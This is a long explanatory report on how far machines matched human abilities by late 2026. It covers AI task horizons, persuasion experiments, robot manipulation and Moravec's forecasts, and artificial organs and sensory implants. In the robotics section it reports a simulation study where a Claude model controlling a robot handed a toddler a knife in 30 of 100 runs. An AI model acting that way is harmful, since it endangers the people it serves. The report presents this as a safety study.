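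By January 2026, the 50 percent time horizon had reached 4 hours 50 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Horizons had been doubling about every four months. A year at that pace would multiply the figure by eight, to almost forty hours, but METR has found it increasingly hard to measure tasks of that length. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this measurement problem was getting worse.

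The weaknesses METR found in Mythos 5 had more to do with judgment than with the length of tasks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to aim for. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably handle frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, did substantially better on tasks with checkable results, but METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

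Models also fall short in tests of office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. That performance is useful to someone who can check the results, but few employers would accept a clerk failing at more than a quarter of the work.

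Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and suggests this is because a computer can check answers automatically in those fields. Developers can then train a model by rewarding it for every correct answer, which is much harder when the result is a matter of opinion or takes months to appear. On long work, models therefore still fall short of people in reliability on well-defined tasks, and in ability on tasks that require deciding what is worth doing.

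### Memory and learning on the job

A carer who visits the same woman every morning learns within a few weeks that she says she is fine when she isn't. Language models, by contrast, learn mainly during training and afterwards normally rely on whatever notes or earlier conversation their software supplies. The University of Sydney article makes the stronger claim that such models "don't really learn".

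AI systems can learn from experience, at least over short periods. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. As MindStudio points out, OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, so the score can't be fairly compared with those of older models tested without one. The test's developers called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

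For learning over weeks, the main gap is in measurement. *Humanity's Last Exam* and *Humanity's First Exam* both present each question afresh, so neither can measure such learning. A proper test would put a model in one job for a month and check whether it made fewer mistakes in the fourth week than in the first, and whether it learned as much as a new employee. Good notes might be an adequate substitute for human memory, but high scores on short tests can't show whether they are.

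### Social understanding and persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

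Some of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. It seems to have won by supplying more material faster. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a person. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without this restriction and about 12 with it, and the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did.

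In the last experiment, professional canvassers and an AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation decision four and a half months later. The effects on opinion also faded after five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for people. Machines have surpassed people at persuasion in text, but the experiments tested only written conversations between strangers, so they don't show how an AI would compare with a canvasser on the doorstep or with a friend.

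Understanding people is a separate ability from persuading them. *CogGym* (2026) compares models' judgments with those of people in published psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to go wrong on the same experiments, giving answers that were too confident and too similar, and they agreed with people far less than people agree with each other. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models can stand in for survey respondents, also found distinct failures across models. Imitating the spread of human answers is only part of understanding people, and a model might do it badly yet be quite good at noticing that a particular person is upset. These results suggest a gap in ability, but the tests are still too indirect to show how much it matters.

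### Creative work

Machines can be creative when someone can check whether a new idea works. Claude's late suggestion in the Riemann proof is one example, and Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

Models have done much worse when the value of an idea is a matter of judgment. In one of METR's newer tasks, models designed evaluations of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tests are narrow, and a small group of specialists may be unusually hard to please, but the results suggest that models are weak at telling good ideas from merely plausible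 ones.

It is hard to measure whether machines match humans at music and fiction. Kurzweil listed music among the skills that machines would soon exhibit, but he didn't say how good it had to be or who would decide. In a blind comparison, readers might prefer a machine's story to the average published one and still not want to read another by the machine. A forecaster who includes novels among the functions that machines will match has to choose between those standards before the comparison begins.

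## Movement and manual skill

At the end of the 1960s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, recalled that the reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen. The best programs for controlling the robots were far less impressive. They could need hours to locate a handful of blocks on a tabletop and lift them, frequently failed altogether, and did much worse than a six-month-old child.

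Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning has been easier to mechanize than perception and movement. Moravec explained it by evolution. Natural selection has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and people are now so good at both that they hardly notice it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought the parts of the brain that do it were poorly organized for it, and that people hadn't realized how badly they reasoned until they had machines to compete with.

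Moravec's best example of the paradox was arithmetic. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) points out that someone doing a sum by hand uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. If the same brain could be rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would outcompute the early computers a millionfold. Those computers seemed powerful because people are so bad at sums. The paradox therefore comes partly from using people as the standard of comparison, since a machine needs very little computing power to match them at arithmetic but a great deal to match them at seeing.

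### Exceptions to the paradox

The paradox describes the first fifty years of robotics well, but it is a poor general law. Machines learned to recognize faces before they learned to converse, although vision is far older than language. If older abilities were always harder to mechanize, the order would have been reversed. Bar-Hillel's example of the toy box in the pen required reasoning, yet computers failed at it for decades. Chess and calculus were easier because their rules are complete and unambiguous.

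Evolutionary age also doesn't explain which movements are hard to mechanize. Humanoid robots can already sprint and box, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), and in the headline, laundry is the real test. If older skills were harder to mechanize, running would be harder than tool use, because animals ran long before any of them used tools.

The choice of examples also exaggerates the pattern. People remember the tasks on which humans and machines differ most, and seldom mention tasks that are easy for both, such as noticing that a light has come on, or hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices.

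A different explanation is that robots lack data. Language models learned from an internet full of text, and nobody has a comparable store of recorded movements. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) also points out this difference. Robots may need a long time to catch up if the difficulty comes from hundreds of millions of years of refinement, but if it comes mostly from missing data, they could improve quickly once companies collect enough of it or find a substitute.

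### Moravec's four generations of robots

Moravec turned the evolutionary explanation into a plan: engineers would add abilities to robots in roughly the order animals had acquired them. The result would be a "universal robot", a general-purpose machine that ran programs for physical chores as a personal computer runs programs for office work. He expected four generations, each lasting about a decade, and based their computing power on his estimate of the brain's. The last three columns compare each generation with what had happened by December 2026.

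| Generation | Computing power | New ability | Date | Order | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2000–2010 | 1,000 MIPS, reptile scale | General perception, manipulation and mobility | Missed | Wrong: due first, still incomplete | Partly right |
| Second, 2010–2020 | 30,000 MIPS, mammal scale | Conditioned learning | Met in laboratories, missed in products | Wrong: came before general manipulation | Mostly right |
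| Third, 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 MIPS, primate scale | Learning in simulation | On time | Wrong: came before general manipulation | Mostly right |
| Fourth, 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 MIPS, human scale | Reasoning | Early for reasoning, not yet due for robots | Wrong: due last, came before general manipulation | Mostly wrong |

The first generation was supposed to climb stairs, find everyday objects and handle most of them. In his 2000 article, Moravec raised the computing power it would need to 5,000 MIPS and predicted its arrival "perhaps by 2010", but no such robot was on sale that year. His forecast was much more accurate for the product he expected to come first, a small robot vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. Companies have since sold millions of these. He thought they would soon gain arms for dusting and picking things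 up and then develop into general household robots, but this has taken much longer than he expected.

Moravec expected second-generation robots to learn from rewards and penalties. Separate programs, called conditioning modules, would discourage the robot's most recent action if it caused a collision and encourage it if the robot finished quickly. Owners could also give feedback by saying "good!" or "bad!". This closely resembles reinforcement learning, which laboratories were using to train robots well before 2020. But most of that training takes place before the robot reaches a customer, whereas Moravec pictured a machine that would work out for itself how to cope with an awkward kitchen. He also expected adaptive robots to be at work everywhere by the end of the second generation, and possibly to become the largest industry on earth.

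Moravec's best prediction was that robots would learn in simulation. A robot can fail thousands of times in a simulated world without breaking anything, and developers now routinely train robots this way. Moravec thought that the robot would run the simulations itself when idle, and that thousands of programmers would have to help build them. Today the simulations run mostly on data-center computers, and AI models help build them.

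Moravec's example of fourth-generation reasoning was a robot that hears that the bathtub is filling, works out that it will overflow, and goes to turn off the tap. Any current language model can work out that the tub will overflow. Getting a robot to walk to an unfamiliar bathroom and turn the tap is harder, although Moravec had expected that ability some thirty years before the reasoning. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis before robots that could be trusted to clean a house were on sale.

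Moravec expected the AI industry to perfect reasoning while roboticists were still working on perception and movement, so the proof alone might not have surprised him. But he wrongly expected that reasoning programs would have to wait until a robot's simulator could give them a tidy, labeled description of the room, because he thought camera images were too large and noisy for them. Current models instead learned from text and pictures together and can interpret camera images directly. Developers can therefore use reasoning, the ability he expected robots to gain last, to help build perception and movement.

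A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the robots' delay, at least by Moravec's figures. His fourth generation of robots needed 30 million MIPS, and computers reached that speed ahead of schedule. An ordinary gaming card is now faster.

### From camera images to movement

Many current robots rely on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. To train one, people typically perform each task hundreds of times with a remote-controlled robot while a computer records the images and the robot's movements. Training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements when it receives similar images. When the robot is working, the network commands a short stretch of movement, then takes in new images before commanding the next, so it can correct a grasp that has started to go wrong.

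A network that is good at short movements can still fail at a long job. Many humanoids therefore use a second model to plan, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. The planner breaks the job into steps, passes each step to the vision-language-action model and checks whether the step worked. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind describes a humanoid, Apollo 2, that was told to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf. It walked to the table, picked up the can, took a few steps to the shelves and put the can in the bin. The company says its planner can manage jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

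Skills learned on one robot used to be very hard to transfer to another, because a movement that works for one arm may be useless for another with different joints. DeepMind reports that a smaller version of its model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, usually from fewer than 200 examples. This matters for Moravec's hope of a single kind of machine with every human ability, because developers would not have to start again with each new body.

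Engineers can also let a general-purpose language model control the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive the joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay hosted by MIT, notes that these models are slow to produce each command and may be less reliable than established robot software, though its author suspects that both problems can be overcome.

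### The car parts and the simulated humanoid

The best-known factory result of late 2026 comes from two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. One model kept track of the job and another controlled the robot's arms and hands. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reported a 96 percent success rate. The head of Apptronik said performance had dropped only slightly when the system moved to the real production line.

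*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (ifeng 凤凰网, 2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long the test lasted or how fast the line was moving. Those details matter. If the robot handles one bracket a minute for eight hours, it makes 480 attempts, and a 4 percent failure rate means about 19 failures every shift. If the robot notices a dropped bracket and picks it up, it loses a few seconds. If it puts the wrong bracket in a container and nobody notices, the mistake could stop the line.

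Moravec learned from makers of factory robots how reliable their customers wanted the machines to be. In 2000 he reported that customers routinely rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, ran over someone's foot or fell down the stairs, but would accept one that went six months between such mistakes. At one bracket a minute, five days a week, a robot would make about 62,000 attempts in six months. One serious mistake in that time would mean a success rate of 99.998 percent. The comparison is harsh, because many of Apollo's failures may have been harmless, but it shows that a robot can do well in a demonstration and still be far less reliable than one that people can leave unattended.

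Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of a broader range of tasks. The firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and set them ten household and industrial tasks. A model could practice each task five times and keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scenes.

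The changes of scene make this a better test of adaptability than repeating one job in one factory. Five practice runs is also far fewer than the hundreds of demonstrations developers usually collect. But a simulation can only approximate friction, the way soft materials deform and the wear on a real robot's joints, and a simulated humanoid can't injure anyone by falling. The score also reflects the whole system, including any software that turned the model's decisions into movements. With only 100 attempts, chance could have moved the result by several points in either direction.

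Robot control is improving quickly. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, which sells robot evaluations, combines results from many tests into an index. The index tracks the odds that the best system would beat π0, an older robot model. Those odds rose 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026 and more than ninefold in the next three months. On tasks that demand precision, the odds showed no measurable improvement for a year and then rose 21-fold. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 drove much of the improvement, and general-purpose language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

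A system's odds of winning are a poor guide to its usefulness, because it can beat a bad rival and still fail at the task. Playground's other measure, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time, is more informative. On five tests that Playground has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Playground also reports that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are unsolved. It projects that, at the recent pace, the best system will within a year complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot test. Three months is a short period from which to project a year of progress, especially when the gains came largely from two new models.

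### Soft objects, awkward grasps and strange rooms

DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on more than 200 tasks. Zhidongxi (智东西), in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA* (2026), compares its success rates on several of them with those of an earlier model.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
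| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping litter into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These large gains make it hard to argue that robots can't learn manual skills at all. The four lowest scores all involve things that change shape or scatter. A toolbox lid moves only around its hinge, but trousers can crumple in countless ways. People fold them with hardly any thought, while a robot has to deal with a new shape after each touch.

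Robots can also recognize an object but fail to grasp it properly. Xinzhiyuan (新智元), in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷*, describes a model that correctly identified a cooking pot but grasped it too awkwardly to carry it. When the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. It was one of four general-purpose models that competed in the fall of 2026 on RoboColiseum, a set of simulated tests. All four did better than Paimon, a dedicated robot model, at following instructions and understanding space, but worse at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves.

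The RoboColiseum testers also removed parts of the control system to see which mattered. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90 to 80 percent, and the average time per task rose from about 33 minutes to 58. In a separate test with four arrangements of blocks, the full system put the block in the box every time, but without a record of its earlier actions it succeeded twice. In both failures it picked up the block but then kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down. The experiments were small, but they suggest that some clumsiness comes from poor information about what just happened and could be fixed without better hands.

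Mistakes about the surroundings can be more serious than a bad grip. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first by describing the situations in writing and then by having the models control a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but when controlling the robot they often misidentified where they were or what was in front of them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, which would presumably be far rarer in a real kitchen, but the experiment shows that a model can respond safely to a written description and still hand a toddler a knife when it controls a robot. Kelly and colleagues measured the same weakness in visual perception with pictures of mugs and keys, where the consequences were less serious.

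### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who taught at MIT for decades and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks many developers are training robots on the wrong data. He aimed his September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity", at companies that hoped to teach humanoids manual skills from videos of people using their hands.

Brooks's argument starts from how much people depend on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light contact, and he cited an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long as usual to light a match, despite being able to see it. A video shows where the fingers went but not how hard they pressed or when the match began to slip, so Brooks concluded that a robot can't learn those things from videos. He added that machine learning had succeeded with speech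 and images partly because engineers already had good ways to record sound and pictures, but they have no comparable tradition of recording touch.

Brooks is right about what videos leave out, but his conclusion also depends on robots needing touch for the same tasks as people, and they may not. The roboticist Benjie Holson designed a set of challenges for humanoids and expected some of them, including putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter, to require a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson said that robots from the company Physical Intelligence had done both using only cameras. A camera can show bread bending under a knife, which is indirect evidence of the pressure on it. Holson admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision and simple grippers.

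Holson's example answers only part of Brooks's argument. Physical Intelligence trained its robots on demonstrations by people operating them remotely, so the data included the robots' own movements and their effects. Brooks was writing about videos of human hands, which lack that information. Vision also helps only when the effect of a force is visible. People can find a coin in a pocket full of keys without looking, and a carer lifting a frail woman can feel her tense up before her face shows any pain. Robots may need touch sensors for tasks like these. Developers can fit such sensors, though, so Brooks's case is stronger against training robots on videos of human hands than against artificial dexterity in general.

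Brooks's view of language models has held up less well. In *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?*, by Samuel Greengard, he said that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". Language models now lead Playground's index and have made rapid gains on precision tasks. Brooks could reply that these models have also learned from a vast number of images, and that language may not be what helps them. That is possible, but their gains would still count against the practical advice to look elsewhere for progress.

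### Robots at work in late 2026

Robots already do a lot of physical work in jobs designed around them. Specialized machines manufacture goods and drive passengers, as Bhamidipaty and colleagues note. These machines are evidence for Moravec's claim that each human function will have a counterpart in some machine, but not for his forecast of universal robots that can do almost any chore. General-purpose robots are at a much earlier stage. The Mercedes-Benz project is still a proof of concept, and DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics 2.5 only to its robotics partners.

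Factories are an easier place to start than homes because an employer can keep the lighting constant, put the bins in the same place every day and keep people out of the way. Homes have pets, stairs, loose rugs and owners who move the furniture, and few households have a technician to call when the robot gets stuck. DeepMind has added a system that adjusts the robot's movements to avoid hazards, and reports that it raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 43 percent when people were nearby. Without the original rate, this increase does not show how safe the robot is.

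A robot can do its task well and still fail to save anyone work. Greengard describes care facilities in Japan that tried out robots for several weeks. Staff found that they had to look after the robots as well as the patients, which increased their workload, and they typically stopped using the robots within a few days. A machine that safely lifted the woman with the sore hip on 96 mornings out of 100 would create the same problem for her visiting carer, because someone would have to be there every morning in case it failed.

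## Organs, senses and other bodily functions

Substitutes for organs face problems that factory robots don't, because they have to work inside a living body, or connected to one, often for years. They need power, usually from a cable through the skin that can let in bacteria. Blood tends to clot when it touches plastic or metal, and the immune system can wall off foreign objects with scar tissue. Repair is also harder. A technician can switch off a faulty hoist and mend it, but only a surgeon can reach a faulty artificial heart, and the patient needs another pump in the meantime.

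Moravec's robots could do without organs, but Bernal's scheme depends on them, and so does the reading of Moravec's sentence that includes bodily functions.

### The bionic man

In 2013 engineers from the Shadow Robot Company in England assembled artificial body parts from laboratories around the world into a walking figure for a television documentary. This "bionic man" took six weeks to build and cost almost $1 million, according to Live Science's *1st Fully Bionic Man Walks, Talks and Breathes*. *Smithsonian's 'bionic man' features artificial heart, prototype body parts* (Garland, 2013) lists more than a dozen parts, including a heart, lung, kidney, pancreas and spleen, implants for sight and hearing, and motorized arms and ankles. The figure had no brain, skin, liver, stomach or intestines.

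Rich Walker, who led the project, said in Smithsonian magazine's *The Insane and Exciting Future of the Bionic Body* that his team had rebuilt more than half of the human body. In *'Bionic man' walks, breathes with artificial parts*, he gave the figure as 60 to 70 percent of human function. Neither figure means much without a rule for counting. Counting organs gives the spleen as much weight as the liver, although people can live without a spleen.

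The bionic man's parts also did not work inside a living body. Its heart pumped artificial blood through plastic veins, so the heart could not cause a dangerous clot or infection, and a computer moved the hands because there were no nerves. Smithsonian magazine noted that several artificial organs could not yet work together in one person, which is the gap in Turing's argument from parts to whole.

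The heart was the only internal organ in the figure that was past the prototype stage. Thirteen years later, that model is still the only total artificial heart US regulators have approved. The chatbot that supplied the bionic man's conversation, by contrast, is outdated. Walker compared its personality to that of an annoying 13-year-old boy, and any current language model would do better.

### Pumping blood

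The bionic man's heart, made by SynCardia, has flexible membranes and valves. These eventually wear out, because a heart that beats 100 times a minute beats more than 50 million times a year. A compressor outside the body drives the heart with pulses of air through two hoses in the chest wall. Bagley (2026), in *With “Real Momentum,” Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter*, reports that in the heart's main trial, 79 percent of the patients who received it survived until they could have a transplant, compared with 46 percent of a control group.

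Doctors use the total artificial heart to keep patients alive until a donor heart arrives, usually for months. *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications* describes 47 patients who depended on it for more than a year. Their median time on the device was 554 days, and the longest was 1,373 days, nearly four years. Although 72 percent received a transplant, 53 percent had infections that spread through the body, and two people died when a membrane burst. These figures exclude everyone who died within the first year.

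A newer artificial heart from BiVACOR has a single moving part, a spinning rotor that magnets hold in place without touching it. It has no valves or membranes to wear out and pushes blood in a continuous stream, though varying the rotor's speed once a second produces a pulse. William Cohn, a surgeon and BiVACOR's chief medical officer, told Bagley that nobody had ever built an airplane with flapping wings and that perhaps nobody should try to build a beating heart. He saw "no reason it shouldn't last indefinitely".

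The longest use that Bagley reports, by a patient in Australia, lasted just over 100 days, which is too short to test Cohn's prediction. Pumps that assist a failing heart without replacing it provide better evidence. Some patients have lived with one for more than a decade. *Technological advances and clinical application of left ventricular assist devices* reports that patients were more likely to survive five years with the HeartMate 3, an assist pump that also has a floating rotor, than with an older pump. Patients with assist pumps still depend on equipment outside the body. Bayón (2026), in *Baterías de 17 horas y duchas ‘plastificadas’*, describes life with one in Spain, including batteries that last 17 hours and plastic wrapping in the shower.

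Blood causes the hardest problems. Patients take drugs to stop it clotting on artificial surfaces, and the drugs make any bleeding more dangerous. Many pumps also exert forces strong enough to damage a protein that blood needs for clotting. Fuchs and Kadio (2026) point out in *Why Total Artificial Hearts Fail* that changing the dose can't solve both the clotting and the bleeding. Two Australians with BiVACOR hearts died of bleeding in the skull several weeks after surgery. An independent review blamed the management of their blood pressure and anti-clotting treatment, not the device, but presumably they needed that treatment because of the device.

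The Aeson, a French artificial heart, has cow tissue on the surfaces that touch blood. A clotting protein stayed intact in its first ten recipients, who used the device for a combined 2,087 days, or about seven months each on average. This is encouraging, but the group was small and the period short.

Cohn's airplane is a good argument against copying the heartbeat, but even a perfect pump would not do everything a heart does. When the heart's upper chambers stretch, they release a hormone that makes the kidneys get rid of salt and water. Fuchs and Kadio note that patients lose this signal when surgeons remove those chambers or cut them off from the circulation, and that neither the SynCardia nor the Aeson replaces it.

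### Filtering blood

For decades, dialysis machines have kept people with failed kidneys alive by passing their blood through a filter outside the body. About 551,000 people in the United States depend on dialysis, according to the American Nephrology Nurses Association. Half of those who have their blood filtered at a clinic die within five years. Many are old or have other serious diseases, so dialysis doesn't explain all of these deaths, but it does much less than a healthy kidney.

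A typical dialysis patient has three sessions a week of about four hours each, or 7 percent of the week. Waste and water build up between sessions and then fall sharply. HMP Global Learning Network reports a study in which longer sessions, up to about four hours, were associated with a lower risk of death. Healthier patients may tolerate longer sessions better, but the result is also consistent with too little filtering contributing to deaths.

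A device that patients could wear all day would avoid these swings, according to *The evolving field of nephrology* (2026). Engineers have found it hard to build one. In a trial described in *The Future of Dialysis and Kidney Xenotransplantation* (2026), five of seven patients completed a planned 24 hours with a wearable machine. The researchers then stopped the trial because carbon dioxide was building up in the cleaning fluid and the flow of blood and fluid kept varying.

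Implantable kidneys are at an even earlier stage. One filter ran for 72 hours in sheep without causing clots, according to *Research Progress and Critical Challenges of Bioartificial Kidneys in Renal Replacement Therapy* (2026). A filter also can't do everything a kidney does. For example, kidneys produce a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, and many dialysis patients have to take a manufactured version.

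### Hearing and sight

Artificial hearing has a much better record. A cochlear implant turns sound from a microphone into electrical pulses that stimulate the nerve leading from the inner ear to the brain. More than a million people have received one, according to *Communication Experiences and Challenges in Adult Cochlear Implant Users* (2026). *Long-Term Outcomes Following Cochlear Implantation* followed 211 implants and found that more than 96 percent were still working after 10 years and 91 percent after 20.

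How much hearing cochlear implants restore depends on the test. Baungaard, Sandvej and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Cochlear Implant Outcomes in Danish Adults*, tested 46 people who had lost their hearing after learning to speak. In a quiet room, participants identified 59 percent of the sounds in short words before the implant operation and 92 percent two years after it. When background noise was as loud as the speech, they identified only 62 percent.

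Those scores slightly overstate the implant's benefit, because most of the patients also wore a hearing aid in the other ear. *Updated Guidelines for Best Practice in the Audiological Management of Adults* (2026) cites a review of results for the implanted ear alone, scored on whole words, which are harder to get right than single sounds. The average score rose from 8 percent to 54 percent. Music is harder still, and *Overcoming the Challenge of Singing Among Cochlear Implant Users* calls it a persistent challenge.

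Most cochlear implant users wear the microphone and processor outside the head. *Rehabilitation of human hearing with a totally implantable cochlear implant* (2025) reports that surgeons have tested a version that sits entirely under the skin in six adults, and a larger trial has followed. Existing implants could help far more people than they do. *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years* estimates that only 2.5 percent of profoundly deaf people had one in 2019.

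Artificial sight is well behind artificial hearing. The bionic man had an Argus II, a retinal implant with 60 electrodes that let blind people see flashes of light but not letters. Its most advanced successor, PRIMA, is a chip two millimeters square with 378 light-sensitive cells. Surgeons place it under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration, a common disease of old age. A camera in a pair of glasses records the scene, and a projector beams it onto the chip in infrared light, which also powers the chip. The chip stimulates the retina's surviving nerve cells.

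PRIMA went on sale in Europe in July 2026, according to Ophthalmology Times' *PRIMA, first brain-computer interface, commercially available in Europe to restore central vision* (2026). In an interview with Retinal Physician, Nitish Mehta, an eye doctor who had no part in the trial, called the results impressive but added some cautions. After a year, 81 percent of the patients tested had improved by a useful amount. Their average acuity was still only about 20/400, well within the American definition of legal blindness, meaning they had to be 20 feet from something that a person with normal sight could make out at 400. They could read smaller print with the glasses' zoom, though slowly. Nineteen of the 38 patients had serious complications, mostly soon after surgery.

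Science Corporation, the chip's manufacturer, announced in *Science Corp. Announces Long-Term (36 Months) Results of PRIMA BCI Clinical Trial* (October 2026) that the average gain had risen from 24.5 letters on an eye chart after one year to 29 after three. But the company had three-year vision results for only 18 of the original 38 patients. If the patients who benefited least dropped out, the average would rise even if nobody's sight improved after the first year. Fourteen of the 18 had gained at least 15 letters, so at least 14 of the original 38 (37 percent) still had a gain of that size.

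PRIMA relies on living cells for most of the retina's work, and its 378 points of light are far fewer than the million nerve fibers Moravec counted. Cochlear implants also rely on a working nerve. Still, unlike artificial hearts, both devices deliver information instead of moving fluid, so they use little power and don't have to sit in the bloodstream, and a patient can survive if they break.

### Limbs and touch

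In 2013 a good artificial hand had a motor in each finger and a menu of preset grips. The owner opened and closed it by tensing muscles in what remained of the arm. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had built a far more capable arm, with 26 joints, and its lead engineer told Smithsonian magazine it could do nearly everything a natural arm could. The main limitation was getting commands to it from the nervous system.

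Surgeons can bypass the damaged nerves by putting electrodes in the brain. Cathy Hutchinson, who could not move her arms or legs, had 96 electrodes in the part of her brain that controls movement. In 2011 she used them to steer a robot arm, which lifted a bottle to her mouth so she could drink. She first had to imagine different movements so that researchers could learn which pattern of signals went with which command. The cable that connected her to the computer passed through her skull, which carried the same risk of infection as a heart pump's power line.

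Touch signals have to travel from the hand to the brain. The motorized fingers stop when they sense enough pressure, which keeps them from crushing a foam cup, but the owner doesn't feel the cup. Researchers have since given a few volunteers sensations of touch by stimulating the brain directly, but these fall far short of what a human hand provides with the 17,000 receptors that Brooks counted.

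Legs pose a different problem because one device has to do many jobs. Hugh Herr, an engineer at MIT who lost both legs below the knee, used eight kinds of artificial leg for running, climbing, swimming and other activities. In 2013 he predicted that a single artificial leg would match a human one at both walking and running in one or two decades, which means by 2033 at the latest.

### Breathing, digestion and other gaps

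The table covers six functions for which no implanted device comes close to replacing the natural organ.

| Function | Main substitute | How long it can work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing | Machines that add oxygen to blood outside the body | Usually days or weeks | A lung that patients can take home |
| Smell | Electronic sensors that recognize particular gases | Years, outside the body | A way to give people back the sense |
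| Digestion | Liquid nutrients fed into a vein | Years | Digesting ordinary food |
| Liver | Machines that remove some toxins from blood | Hours or days at a time | Making proteins and bile, storing sugar |
| Immunity | Infusions of antibodies from donors or factories | Weeks for each dose | Learning to fight new infections |
| Gestation | Incubators for premature babies | The last months of pregnancy | More than the first half of pregnancy |

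The lung should be one of the easier organs to replicate, because its main job is to let oxygen into the blood and carbon dioxide out. But an artificial lung has to pass blood through many tiny tubes, and blood clots in them.

The liver and the immune system are harder for a different reason. By comparison, the artificial pancreas that the pharmaceutical scientist Joan Taylor was developing in 2013 worked because it only had to respond to one chemical by releasing another. It held a reservoir of insulin behind a gel, which softened to let insulin out when blood sugar rose and hardened again when it fell. Every few weeks someone would refill the reservoir with a syringe. Even so, the device produced painful scar tissue in pigs, and it replaced only one of the pancreas's jobs, since a natural pancreas also makes digestive enzymes.

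The liver does hundreds of jobs at once. The same cells make the proteins that blood needs to clot, turn poisonous ammonia into urea, store and release sugar, break down drugs and produce bile. Engineers could try to build a unit for each job, but every unit would need its own enzymes and raw materials. Liver cells also replace enzymes as they wear out, so a lasting substitute would have to include something like a chemical factory that maintains itself.

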